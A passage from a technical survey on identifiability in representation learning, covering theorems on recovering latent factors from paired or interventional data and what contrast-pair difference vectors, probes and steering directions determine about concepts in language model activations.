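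In these models, however, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although the training data guaranteed at most one of them for one factor. Shu and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. They leave open where this bias comes from, but think it misled earlier researchers into believing that labels or share pairs for a factor are enough to disentangle it. They also found exceptions to the correlation in a public library of more than 10,000 other models. One model had a variable that was consistent with object colour but also changed the object's type, and another had a variable that changed only the colour but stood for different colours depending on the other factors. If a researcher gets both properties from change pairs for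 one factor, one of them therefore comes from the network's inductive bias, and the researcher cannot count on it with a different network or different data.

### Pairs that share unknown factors

Often nobody has recorded what changed between two observations. For instance, some joints of a robot arm will have moved between two nearby video frames, and others won't have. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can still identify every factor.

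In their model, *d* independent factors with continuous distributions generate the first image. A random set *S* of these factors keeps its values in the second image, and the other *k* factors get new random values. The researcher knows *k* but not *S*. The theorem requires that for every factor *i*, two randomly chosen pairs have a positive chance of overlapping in that factor alone:

$$P\left(S \cap S' = \{i\}\right) > 0 \quad \text{for all } i$$

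Any model that reproduces the pairs under these assumptions then recovers each factor, up to order and an invertible function.

To see how the overlap helps, suppose some pairs share size and shape and others share shape and colour. In each pair of the first kind, two learned variables must keep their values even though colour changes, so they can depend only on size and shape. In the second kind, the two learned variables that keep their values can depend only on shape and colour. The theorem's assumptions ensure that the same learned variables stay fixed in all pairs with the same *S*, and that the learned sets overlap as much as the true ones. One learned variable therefore belongs to both sets and can depend only on shape. This is the intersection rule again, but it works without labels for the two kinds of pair.

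The published proof also includes the claim that, for a single fixed *S*, the changed variables separate from the shared ones. This claim is too strong if two or more factors change. A model could apply the swirl from the previous section to two changed factors, with an angle that depends on a shared factor, and reproduce every pair with that *S*. The theorem still holds because the overlaps between different sets rule out such solutions.

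Read literally, the condition on overlaps excludes some of the most natural data. If there are ten factors and one changes in each pair, the shared sets of any two pairs overlap in at least eight factors. For two shared sets to overlap in a single factor, at least five factors have to change. The argument seems to work for the overlap of more than two sets as well. Pairs with one change would then also qualify, as long as each factor changes in some of them.

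In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues adapted the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few variables and reconstructs the image from them. For each pair, their version estimates which variables are shared by finding those that differ least between the two images, then gives those variables the same values for both. This does not require knowing *k*. They trained 6,000 models on pairs from five image datasets, one of them showing a real robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models trained on pairs were consistently better at disentangling the factors, and did best when few factors changed. Reconstruction error on the pairs was a usable guide for choosing a good model, so that step required no labels either.

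One comparison included an older method that is given the factor that changed within a pair and assumes all the others stayed the same. When that assumption was true, the extra knowledge generally helped on the robot images. When other factors had changed too, performance fell, and it fell more on datasets with more factors. For contrast pairs, this means that correct but incomplete knowledge of what differs can be worse than having the method infer what changed.

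### Pairs in which a block never changes

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), covers the case where some variables stay the same in every pair. The paper divides the underlying variables into content *c*, which both members of a pair always share, and style *s*, which may change. Its motivating example is an image paired with an altered copy that shows the same object in different colours.

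The content is block-identified if the learned variables $\hat c$ satisfy

$$\hat c = h(c)$$

for some invertible function *h*. They then contain all the information about the content and none that comes only from the style. The variables do not have to be independent, and content may even influence style. The theorem does require the researcher to know the number of content variables. Each style variable must also change in some of the pairs, and small changes must be possible from any starting value.

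The researcher can recover the block by training an encoder *g* to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\right\|^2 - H\left(g(x)\right)$$

where *x* and $\tilde x$ are the two members of a pair, *g* has one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable, and the entropy *H* measures how evenly the outputs spread over that range. The first term penalises any difference between the two members. If an output depended on style, it would differ in some share of the pairs, so the best encoder must ignore style. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would also make the first term zero, but its entropy would be as low as possible. Maximising the entropy forces the encoder to keep all of the content. To show that an encoder can achieve both aims at once, von Kügelgen and colleagues use Darmois's construction, the same one that produces false solutions for unpaired data. Here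 it turns the content into evenly spread outputs. Many contrastive learning methods minimise approximately this loss, so the theorem helps to explain why they work.

The members of the block remain mixed with each other, and more pairs of the same kind would not separate them.

The theorem also does not isolate the part that changes. If pairs of inputs differ only in honesty, treated as a continuous quantity, the theorem recovers everything except honesty, as a block. A second version of the theorem uses an invertible encoder with an additional output, which must carry the information about honesty. But that output could be honesty plus topic. In the terms of Shu and colleagues, the block is consistent, so the additional output is restricted to honesty, but that output may not be consistent with honesty.

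In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried to predict the true variables from the encoder's outputs. The outputs explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content in all four set-ups. They explained about 7% of the variation in style when all variables were independent, but 80% when style depended on content and the variables within each block were correlated. The theorem allows this, because a representation that captures content perfectly also predicts whatever depends on content. A probe could therefore decode style from a representation that has no separate variable for it.

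Image experiments showed that it is hard to change only the intended property. The researchers rendered scenes with seven classes of object and known positions, rotations and hues. When they changed the hues directly and rendered each scene again, a classifier could read the object's class perfectly from the trained encoder. When they distorted the colours of the finished image instead, the classifier's score fell to 0.42. With small random crops, the encoder kept the background hue almost perfectly, but the score for object class was 0.14, no better than guessing. Cropping and distorting colours together brought the score back to 1.00. The theorem assumes a perfect optimum, at which the encoder would have kept every property that the crops left unchanged, but in practice it kept one and lost others.

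### Pairs before and after an intervention

The researcher can rule out mixtures such as honesty plus topic by making assumptions about how the changed variable gets its new value. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, by Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), makes such assumptions for variables that influence each other. In one of its test cases, a simulated robot arm presses buttons on lights, and some of the lights can make others brighter.

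The model gives each variable $z_i$ its own noise $\varepsilon_i$, which stands for everything that affects it apart from the other variables:

$$z_i = f_i\left(\varepsilon_i;\, z_{\text{parents of } i}\right)$$

The parents of a variable are its direct causes. To make a pair, one draws the noise, computes all the variables and records the observation *x*. Then an intervention replaces one variable with a new random value, or leaves everything as it was. One keeps the noise of all the other variables fixed and recomputes their values from the equations to get the second observation $\tilde x$. The pair is counterfactual because $\tilde x$ shows what the same scene would have looked like if that one variable had been different. Several variables may differ between the two observations, because changing one light also affects the lights downstream.

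The researcher sees only *x* and $\tilde x$, and knows neither the target of the intervention nor the graph of causes. The theorem assumes that each variable is a real number, that every variable is sometimes the target, and that the interventions are perfect, meaning that the new value does not depend on the variable's parents. Two models that produce the same distribution of pairs then have the same variables and the same causal graph, up to order and an invertible function of each variable. The proof compares the true model with an alternative that has variables $z' = \varphi(z)$, in three steps:

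1. **Match the interventions.** With *n* variables, the pairs $(z, \tilde z)$ from interventions on one particular variable fill a surface of dimension *n* + 1, with *n* dimensions for the starting point and one for the new value. The surfaces for different targets overlap in a set of probability zero. Since φ is smooth and invertible and reproduces the distribution of pairs, it has to map each surface onto a single surface of the alternative model. Each target *i* thus corresponds to exactly one target *i*′ in the alternative.
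2. **Show that each variable depends on one other.** In the alternative model, the new value $\tilde z'_{i'}$ is independent of the starting point, because the intervention is perfect. In the true model, it is a function of the new value $\tilde z_i$ and the starting point *z*. For every *z*, this function must therefore turn the distribution of $\tilde z_i$ into the same distribution of $\tilde z'_{i'}$. On the real line there are only two smooth ways to do this, one increasing and one decreasing, and a smooth function cannot jump between them as *z* varies. It follows that $z'_{i'}$ depends on $z_i$ and on no other variable.
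3. **Match the graphs.** If an intervention on one variable affects a second, the corresponding intervention must affect the corresponding variable in the alternative model. The two models therefore agree on which variables are upstream of which. A similar argument about the noise shows that they also agree on the direct causes and on how each variable depends on them.

The second step fails if interventions are imperfect. Suppose that $z_1$ influences $z_2$, and an alternative model uses $z_1$ and $z_2' = z_1 + z_2$. If an intervention gives $z_2$ a new value that does not depend on $z_1$, the new $z_2'$ equals that value plus $z_1$. In the alternative model, the new value of $z_2'$ therefore depends on its parent $z_1$, so requiring perfect interventions rules that model out. If new values may depend on the parents, both models are allowed and produce the same pairs. Brehmer and colleagues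 consider the assumption of perfect interventions arguably the biggest mismatch between their theorem and many real systems.

When a variable is never a target, the pairs can also fail to distinguish it from a mixture of itself and other variables. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent, with interventions only on $z_1$. An alternative model could again replace $z_2$ with $z_2' = z_1 + z_2$, this time with $z_1$ influencing $z_2'$. Each intervention on $z_1$ shifts $z_2'$ by the same amount as $z_1$, as this model predicts, so the pairs cannot rule it out. They still identify $z_1$, but not $z_2$ or the causal graph. Brehmer and colleagues note that partial recovery may be possible in such cases and leave a general description of what can be recovered to later work.

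The theorem also depends on the variables being real numbers. If a variable is a position on a circle and is evenly distributed, rotating it by any amount leaves its distribution unchanged, and that amount can vary smoothly with another variable. The paper constructs two models of this kind that have different causal graphs but produce the same pairs. The theorem also doesn't cover variables with only two values, such as true and false.

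Brehmer and colleagues built an autoencoder that learns the causal structure along with the variables. On images of the robot arm and the lights, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for disentanglement and recovered the correct causal graph. A similar model that assumed independent factors scored 0.34, although it identified the target of each intervention just as accurately. Identifying the interventions' targets was therefore not enough to recover the variables. The autoencoder worked reliably for up to about ten variables, and had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off.

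### Separate datasets instead of pairs

Counterfactual pairs are hard to obtain in many fields, since an experimenter can rarely repeat a situation with all the noise unchanged. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) instead uses separate datasets of unpaired observations, one for each intervention. Its theorem for any number of variables requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The researcher must know the number of variables and which two datasets share a target, but not what that target is.

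To see why two datasets help, compare how common an observation *x* is in each. The mixing function and all the other variables contribute the same factor to both densities, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)} = \frac{\tilde p_i(z_i)}{\tilde p'_i(z_i)}$$

Here $\tilde p_i$ and $\tilde p'_i$ are the distributions that the two interventions give to $z_i$. If their ratio always rises or always falls with $z_i$, it determines $z_i$ up to an invertible function. This happens, for example, when both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance and different means. With only two variables, one dataset without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to identify both, unless the distributions happen to be related in a very special way.

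*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) describes which variables remain mixed, for a given causal graph, when full recovery is impossible. Its results allow interventions on several unknown variables at once if the variables do not affect each other at the same moment.

The table lists what each theorem requires and what it leaves undetermined. "Up to relabelling" means up to the order of the variables and an invertible function of each one.

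| Result | Data | Main assumptions | What the data determine | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, share pairs | Pairs known to agree in one factor | Factors may be correlated | Consistency for that factor | Whether changing the learned variable affects other factors |
| Shu and colleagues, change pairs | Pairs known to differ in one factor only | Factors may be correlated | Restrictiveness for that factor | Whether the learned variable also reflects other factors |
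| Locatello and colleagues, 2020 | Pairs that share an unknown set of factors | Independent factors, known number of changes, shared sets that overlap in each single factor | Each factor, up to relabelling | Which factor is which |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021 | Pairs that always share one block | Known block size, every other variable sometimes changes | The shared block, up to an invertible function | The separate variables in the block, and those outside it |
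| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs before and after an unknown intervention, with the noise fixed | Real-valued variables, perfect interventions on each of them | Each variable and the causal graph, up to relabelling | Which variable is which |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023 | Two separate datasets for each variable | Known number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each | Each variable and the causal graph, up to relabelling | Which variable is which |

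## What do differences between a language model's activations determine?

The theorems on paired data apply to contrast pairs only as far as their parts have counterparts in a language model, and only some of these counterparts fit well. The most useful way to match them assumes that activations are a linear mixture of concepts. Difference vectors then show the direction in which an activation moves when a concept changes. Reading the concept's value from an activation usually requires a different direction, and finding that direction requires information about other concepts.

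### From theorems to networks

The theorems' underlying variables correspond to concepts such as truth, politeness and topic, and their observations to activations. The mixing function has two stages. Some process turns concept values into a text, and then the network turns the text into an activation. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two stages into one unknown function from concepts to activations.

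The theorems require the same mixing function for both members of a pair. Contrast pairs plausibly meet this requirement, since the researcher runs the same network on both texts and reads the same layer, but other requirements are harder to meet.

The theorem by Brehmer and colleagues covers interventions that change one variable while the noise behind all the others stays fixed. Rewording a prompt is not such an intervention. To make "Cats are mammals" false, we have to replace a word, and "Cats are reptiles" is also a rarer sentence that mentions a different class of animals. The yes-no pairs of Burns and colleagues avoid these differences, but their final word changes along with truth. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study how models represent different languages. They pair words with their translations and describe such pairs as a practical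 proxy for ideal interventions.

The mixing function also cannot be invertible if there are more concepts than an activation has dimensions. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues expect far more, potentially billions of concepts.

A third mismatch is that many concepts have only two values, which the theorem by Brehmer and colleagues does not allow. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that the last-layer activations of a model trained to predict the next token are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities that concepts have certain values, given the text so far. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the text nearly determines the concepts. This result avoids the mismatch because log-probabilities are real numbers even for yes-or-no concepts. But they measure how strongly a text suggests that a concept is present, which may differ from whether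 it is present, so a well-written falsehood could have a high log-probability for truth.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

Identifiability theory deals with hidden variables. A language model might seem to have none, because a researcher can read every activation and weight and run the model on any input. It is therefore unclear what could remain unidentified.

The researcher still does not know which directions belong to which concepts. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the researcher reads the values (5, 2). This could be the sum of (2, 0) for truth and (3, 2) for compliance with the user's request, or it could come from a single concept with the direction (5, 2). Reading the two numbers more precisely would not help decide between these explanations.

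Full access to a trained network removes one ambiguity. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's value as the dot product of a concept vector *a* with a vector *Z* of underlying variables. This value stays the same if we replace *a* with *Ta* and *Z* with $T^{-\top}Z$, where *T* is any invertible matrix and $T^{-\top}$ is the transpose of its inverse. Someone who has to learn *Z* from data therefore cannot determine *T*. In a trained network, the activations take the place of *Z* and can be read directly, so this ambiguity does not arise for that network.

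Rajendran and colleagues also note that the data contain no information about concepts outside the span of those that vary. Full access does not remove this limit, but the researcher can collect new data. If a set of pairs does not separate truth from compliance, the researcher can write new pairs that do and run the model on them, but they must first suspect that compliance is involved.

### The linear model

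Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues assume that the mixing is linear. Let the vector *z* list the values of all concepts, and let *h* be the activation:

$$h = Az = \sum_j z_j a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is column *j* of the unknown matrix *A*. It is the encoding direction of concept *j*, the direction in which the activation moves when that concept changes and the others stay fixed. The two activations in a pair then differ by

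$$h^+ - h^- = A(z^+ - z^-) = A\,\Delta z$$

If the model also had a constant offset, it would cancel in the subtraction. Averaging over *N* pairs gives the contrast vector

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A\,\Delta z_i = A\,\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_j \overline{\Delta z_j}\; a_j$$

where the bar marks an average over pairs. The mean difference is thus *A* times the mean change in the concepts, which has several consequences.

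- **Concepts that never change within a pair drop out.** This is true even if they vary from one pair to the next. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compare "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same in both texts, so the difference vector depends only on the changes in the adjective, the colour and the texture.
- **Concepts that change equally often in both directions drop out of the mean.** They are still part of each difference vector. This is how the word "Yes" disappears when half of the questions have the answer yes.
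- **Concepts that change together arrive as a sum.** If politeness rises by half a unit whenever truth rises by one, the contrast vector is $a_{\text{truth}} + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{polite}}$, and nothing in these pairs shows where one part ends and the other begins.

The principal component recipe has a similar problem. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the concept changes, the difference vectors have covariance $ACA^\top$. The first principal component therefore lies in the span of the encoding directions of the concepts that vary, but it is generally a mixture of those directions. This can happen even if the concepts change independently, because principal components are always perpendicular to each other and encoding directions may not be.

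Taking differences also eases the problem of too many concepts. The matrix *A* may have far more columns than rows, but the differences depend only on the columns for concepts that vary within pairs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues assume that these columns are linearly independent, which is possible if the number of varying concepts does not exceed the dimension of the activation. If the concept changes are also diverse enough to span all the varying concepts, the difference vectors determine those changes up to an invertible linear map. The researcher then knows the subspace in which the varying concepts lie, but not which direction encodes each one.

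Linearity is an idealisation. If the mixing function is curved, the difference vector for a concept also depends on the pair's starting text. Some concepts need more than one direction even in a linear model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) mentions days of the week and months, which some models arrange in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and an average of such steps represents neither.

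### Two concepts in two dimensions

An invented example with two concepts shows what contrast pairs leave open. Let *t* be the truth of a response and *k* its compliance with the user's request, and let the encoding directions be (2, 0) for truth and (3, 2) for compliance:

$$h = t\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} + k\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2t+3k\\2k\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that a researcher builds ideal pairs, in which truth rises from 0 to 1 and compliance stays the same. Every difference vector is (2, 0), so the contrast vector is exactly the encoding direction of truth. To use it as a probe, the researcher takes the dot product with a new activation:

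$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\cdot h = 2(2t+3k) = 4t + 6k$$

The score depends more on compliance than on truth. A true response that refuses the request scores 4, while a false response that complies scores 6. But in each of the researcher's pairs, the true member scores 4 points higher than the false one, so accuracy would be perfect on a test that only compares the members of these pairs.

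The researcher needs a readout direction, a direction *w* whose dot product with the activation gives the value of truth whatever the compliance. It has to satisfy two equations:

$$w\cdot\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = 1, \qquad w\cdot\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix} = 0$$

The solution is $w = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac34)$. The second equation contains the encoding direction of compliance, and pairs that vary only truth provide no information about that direction. Every direction of the form $(\tfrac12, s)$ scores perfectly on those pairs, and on a new activation it returns $t + (\tfrac32 + 2s)k$. The readout directions for truth and compliance are the rows of $A^{-1}$, and the one for compliance is $(0, \tfrac12)$.

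| Truth *t* | Compliance *k* | Activation | Dot product with (2, 0) | Dot product with (1/2, −3/4) | Dot product with (0, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (3, 2) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (5, 2) | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast vector (2, 0) is the right direction for steering truth, even though it is the wrong one for reading it. Adding it to an activation raises truth by 1 and leaves compliance unchanged, whereas adding the readout direction $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac34)$ raises truth by about 0.81 and also lowers compliance by about 0.38. This matches the theorem by Shu and colleagues, in which pairs that differ in one factor guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency.

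Now suppose that truth and compliance always change together, perhaps because the researcher compares helpful, honest responses with evasive, false ones. Every difference vector is then (5, 2). The readout for truth gives a difference of 1 on every pair, and so does the readout for compliance:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\-\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}5\\2\end{pmatrix} = 1, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0\\\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}5\\2\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

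Both readouts fit equally well, and so does any weighted average of the two. Their scores differ when truth rises by 1 and compliance falls by 1. The activation then moves by (−1, −2), which the first readout scores as +1 and the second as −1. The contrast vector (5, 2) gives the score 10*t* + 19*k*, so its score for this change is also negative, at −9. If the researcher calls this vector a truth direction, the name comes from what the pairs were intended to contrast.

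A readout for truth exists whichever pairs the researcher collects, but the pairs and the recipe decide whether the fitted direction follows truth.

### Finding a readout direction from data

The dataset may still contain the missing information about compliance. Suppose again that only truth changes within pairs, but both responses comply in half of the pairs and both refuse in the other half. No difference vector contains (3, 2), but the activations vary along it. A classifier that uses the activations can correct for this variation, whereas subtracting one member of each pair from the other removes it.

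Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes, makes the correction explicitly:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} v$$

Here *v* is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary among texts with the same label. Multiplying *v* by the inverse of $\Sigma_W$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons other than the label. In the example, nearly all the variation within a class is along (3, 2). If there is also a little random noise in every direction, the discriminant is approximately proportional to (2, −3), the direction of the correct readout $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac34)$. The researcher doesn't need labels for compliance, but compliance has to vary among texts with the same truth label. The method cannot correct for a concept that is constant in the fitting data and varies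 only later.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all the activations recovers a vector proportional to the mean difference. A probe's weights and the direction in which the classes differ are therefore related but distinct. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly distinguishes decoding probes, which predict a property from activations, from encoding probes, which predict activations from properties. It notes that neuroscientists already use both.

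Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the distinction matters in real models. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ applies most of the correction for other variation, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They used true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews, in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each direction, they measured how well it classified new texts and how strongly it steered the model. To make the steering comparison fair, they adjusted the strength until every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

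In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classification was. Comparisons at ten depths in each model gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. The linear model explains why the two best directions differ, but not why, for positive and negative reviews, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. That gain shrank or disappeared when classification and steering used matching texts, so it may partly reflect differences between the texts. The two classes in these data also contain different texts instead of controlled pairs, so their mean difference may include other concepts.

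### Are angles facts about the model?

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine. In the two-concept example, the cosine between the encoding directions of truth and compliance is

$$\frac{(2,0)\cdot(3,2)}{\|(2,0)\|\,\|(3,2)\|} = \frac{6}{2\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.83$$

One might conclude that the model treats truth and compliance as closely related. But suppose that these activations come from the last layer, where the model multiplies them by a matrix *U* to get a score for each possible next token. We could build a second model with activations $h' = A^{-1}h$ and output matrix $U' = UA$. Its scores are

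$$U'h' = UAA^{-1}h = Uh$$

The second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first for every text, but its encoding directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The angle between the directions depends on the coordinates of the model's activations, and the model's behaviour does not determine those coordinates.

Encoding and readout directions change differently under such a transformation. If every activation *h* becomes *Mh*, an encoding direction *a* becomes *Ma*, but a readout direction *w* has to become $M^{-\top}w$ to give the same values as before. Yao and colleagues point out that both are stored as lists of the same length, so researchers often compare them or substitute one for the other. In the second model of the example, the encoding and readout directions happen to coincide, so projecting onto the contrast vector would give the right answer, even though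 the same procedure fails in another model with identical behaviour.

Some quantities do not depend on the choice of coordinates. If *M* is invertible, readouts keep the same values, and a set of directions spans the same number of dimensions. A contrast vector computed as a mean difference is multiplied by *M* in the new coordinates, so it represents the same change in concepts. One computed as the first principal component may represent a different change, because stretching the space can change which direction has the most variance. Yao and colleagues note that even a probe depends on the coordinates if the researcher fits it with the usual penalty on large weights.

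### What identical predictions determine

The freedom to choose coordinates has limits. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute the probability of the next token *y* after a text *x* as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(h(x)\cdot u_y\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(h(x)\cdot u_{y'}\right)}$$

where *h*(*x*) is the last activation and $u_y$ is the output vector of token *y*. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are of this form. Suppose that a second model, with activations *h*′ and output vectors *u*′, assigns the same probabilities to all tokens after all texts. The proof that its activations are a linear transformation of the first model's has three steps:

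1. Divide the probability of a token *y* by that of a reference token $y_0$. The denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives $(u_y - u_{y_0})\cdot h(x) = (u'_y - u'_{y_0})\cdot h'(x)$.
2. Write down this equation for *d* different tokens, where *d* is the number of entries in an activation. If the differences between output vectors are the columns of the matrices *L* and *L*′, the equations together say that $L^\top h(x) = L'^\top h'(x)$.
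3. If both matrices are invertible, $h'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top h(x)$. The matrix in front of *h*(*x*) is the same for every text.

The third step requires a diversity condition, which is that at least *d* + 1 tokens have sufficiently different output vectors. Under this condition, the last-layer activations of two models with the same predictions can differ only by an invertible linear map. Roeder and colleagues trained two copies of a small word-prediction model with two-dimensional activations on the same text. The two sets of activations looked different but were close to linear transformations of each other.

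This theorem relates one trained model to another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) emphasises that the theorem does not relate a model to the concepts behind the text. If one model has a direction for truth, the other has a corresponding direction, but the theorem does not help to find either.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models' activations to have different numbers of dimensions. If the output vectors differ only within some subspace, the component of an activation orthogonal to that subspace can change in any way, even nonlinearly, without affecting predictions. The parts that do affect predictions must still match between the two models up to a linear map.

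Some linear properties therefore hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, a linear function of a model's activation on a text might give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would assign after reading the text and the question "Is the text written in English?". The theorem applies to this property if the activations and output vectors involved lie in the parts that affect predictions. Whether a linear probe can decode the answer then depends only on the model's behaviour, and a change of coordinates cannot affect it.

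A model's predictions don't fully determine which differences between its vectors are parallel. For example, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the subspace that affects predictions, this happens exactly when the log probability ratio of one pair is the same multiple of the other pair's ratio after every possible text. Outside that subspace, the differences might not be parallel in another model that makes the same predictions. Yet researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot whole vectors. To explain this, Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that training favours models in which the parts of the vectors that don't affect predictions are small.

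The theorems also assume that the two models make exactly the same predictions and have the same vocabulary. Real models meet neither condition, so whether the result roughly holds for them has to be tested. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models, using neutral text without labels. They then used these maps to transfer directions from one model to another, with separate rules for probes and steering vectors because the two transform differently. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probe had. The transferred mean differences kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

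### The causal inner product

One response to the ambiguity is to measure angles in a way that does not depend on coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles) that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely in any combination, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman.

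Each concept has two directions. Averaging the differences between output vectors over word pairs, such as English words and their French translations, gives a direction that measures the concept in an activation. It corresponds to a readout direction. The other direction changes the concept when we add it to an activation and leaves causally separable concepts alone, which makes it an encoding direction. For two readout directions *w* and *w*′, Park and colleagues propose

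$$\langle w, w'\rangle_C = w^\top \Sigma_u^{-1} w'$$

where $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying a readout direction by $\Sigma_u^{-1}$ turns it into an encoding direction.

The two-concept example shows how this works. Suppose that each token's output vector is a weighted sum of the readout directions for truth and compliance, and that the weights are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and have variance one. Then

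$$\Sigma_u^{-1} = AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix}13 & 6\\ 6 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_u^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\-\tfrac34\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The readout direction of truth becomes its encoding direction, and the causal inner product of the two readouts is 0. Changing coordinates would not alter this result, because the covariance matrix would change to compensate exactly. But the calculation depends on the weights being uncorrelated. If tokens that indicate truth also tended to indicate compliance, the covariance would no longer separate the two concepts, even if the concepts could in principle vary freely.

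Park and colleagues support their choice by observing that causally separable concepts are nearly perpendicular in a real model. The strength of this evidence is disputed. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of around 0.016. Multiplying by the inverse covariance can also make directions perpendicular, because it removes correlations.

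Marinov and colleagues accept that near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence and look at the exceptions instead. They computed the causal inner product for 28 pairs of languages in three models. Most contrasts that shared no language were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Random directions would not produce this pattern, so the angles reflect something about the model, which could be the vocabulary and spelling that related languages share or a relationship between the languages as concepts. Adding the directions to activations shifted the probabilities of the intended words but gave only limited control over the generated text.

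### How much freedom a transformer has

We can apply an arbitrary linear map at the last layer only if we can choose the rest of the model freely. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to the same vector, called the residual stream, at each position, so a change of coordinates there has to work for all the layers at once.

The main restriction comes from normalisation. In many current models, each layer first divides the vector by its root mean square (RMSNorm). A rotation leaves the vector's length unchanged, so the model can rotate before or after dividing and get the same result. Stretching the vector in one direction only would change the number the model divides by, and therefore the result. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the remaining freedom as one overall scale and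 one rotation or reflection, shared by all layers. The nonlinear functions inside the layers do not restrict this freedom further, because the weights before such a function can undo the rotation and the weights after it can apply the rotation again, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay in place and differ enough between entries, the only rotations and reflections still possible are those that reorder the entries and flip their signs. Moving the gains into the neighbouring weights makes all rotations possible again. Randomly reordering the entries of Llama-3.1-8B's activations and flipping their signs, with matching changes to the weights, altered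 the next-token scores by less than 0.0001.

All of these operations preserve cosines, so none of them can turn a cosine of 0.83 in the residual stream into 0. Other parts of the model allow reparameterisations that change cosines. After the last normalisation, we can multiply one gain by ten and divide the matching weights in the output matrix by ten without changing the predictions. In the two-concept example, doing this to the second entry reduces the cosine from 0.83 to 0.15.

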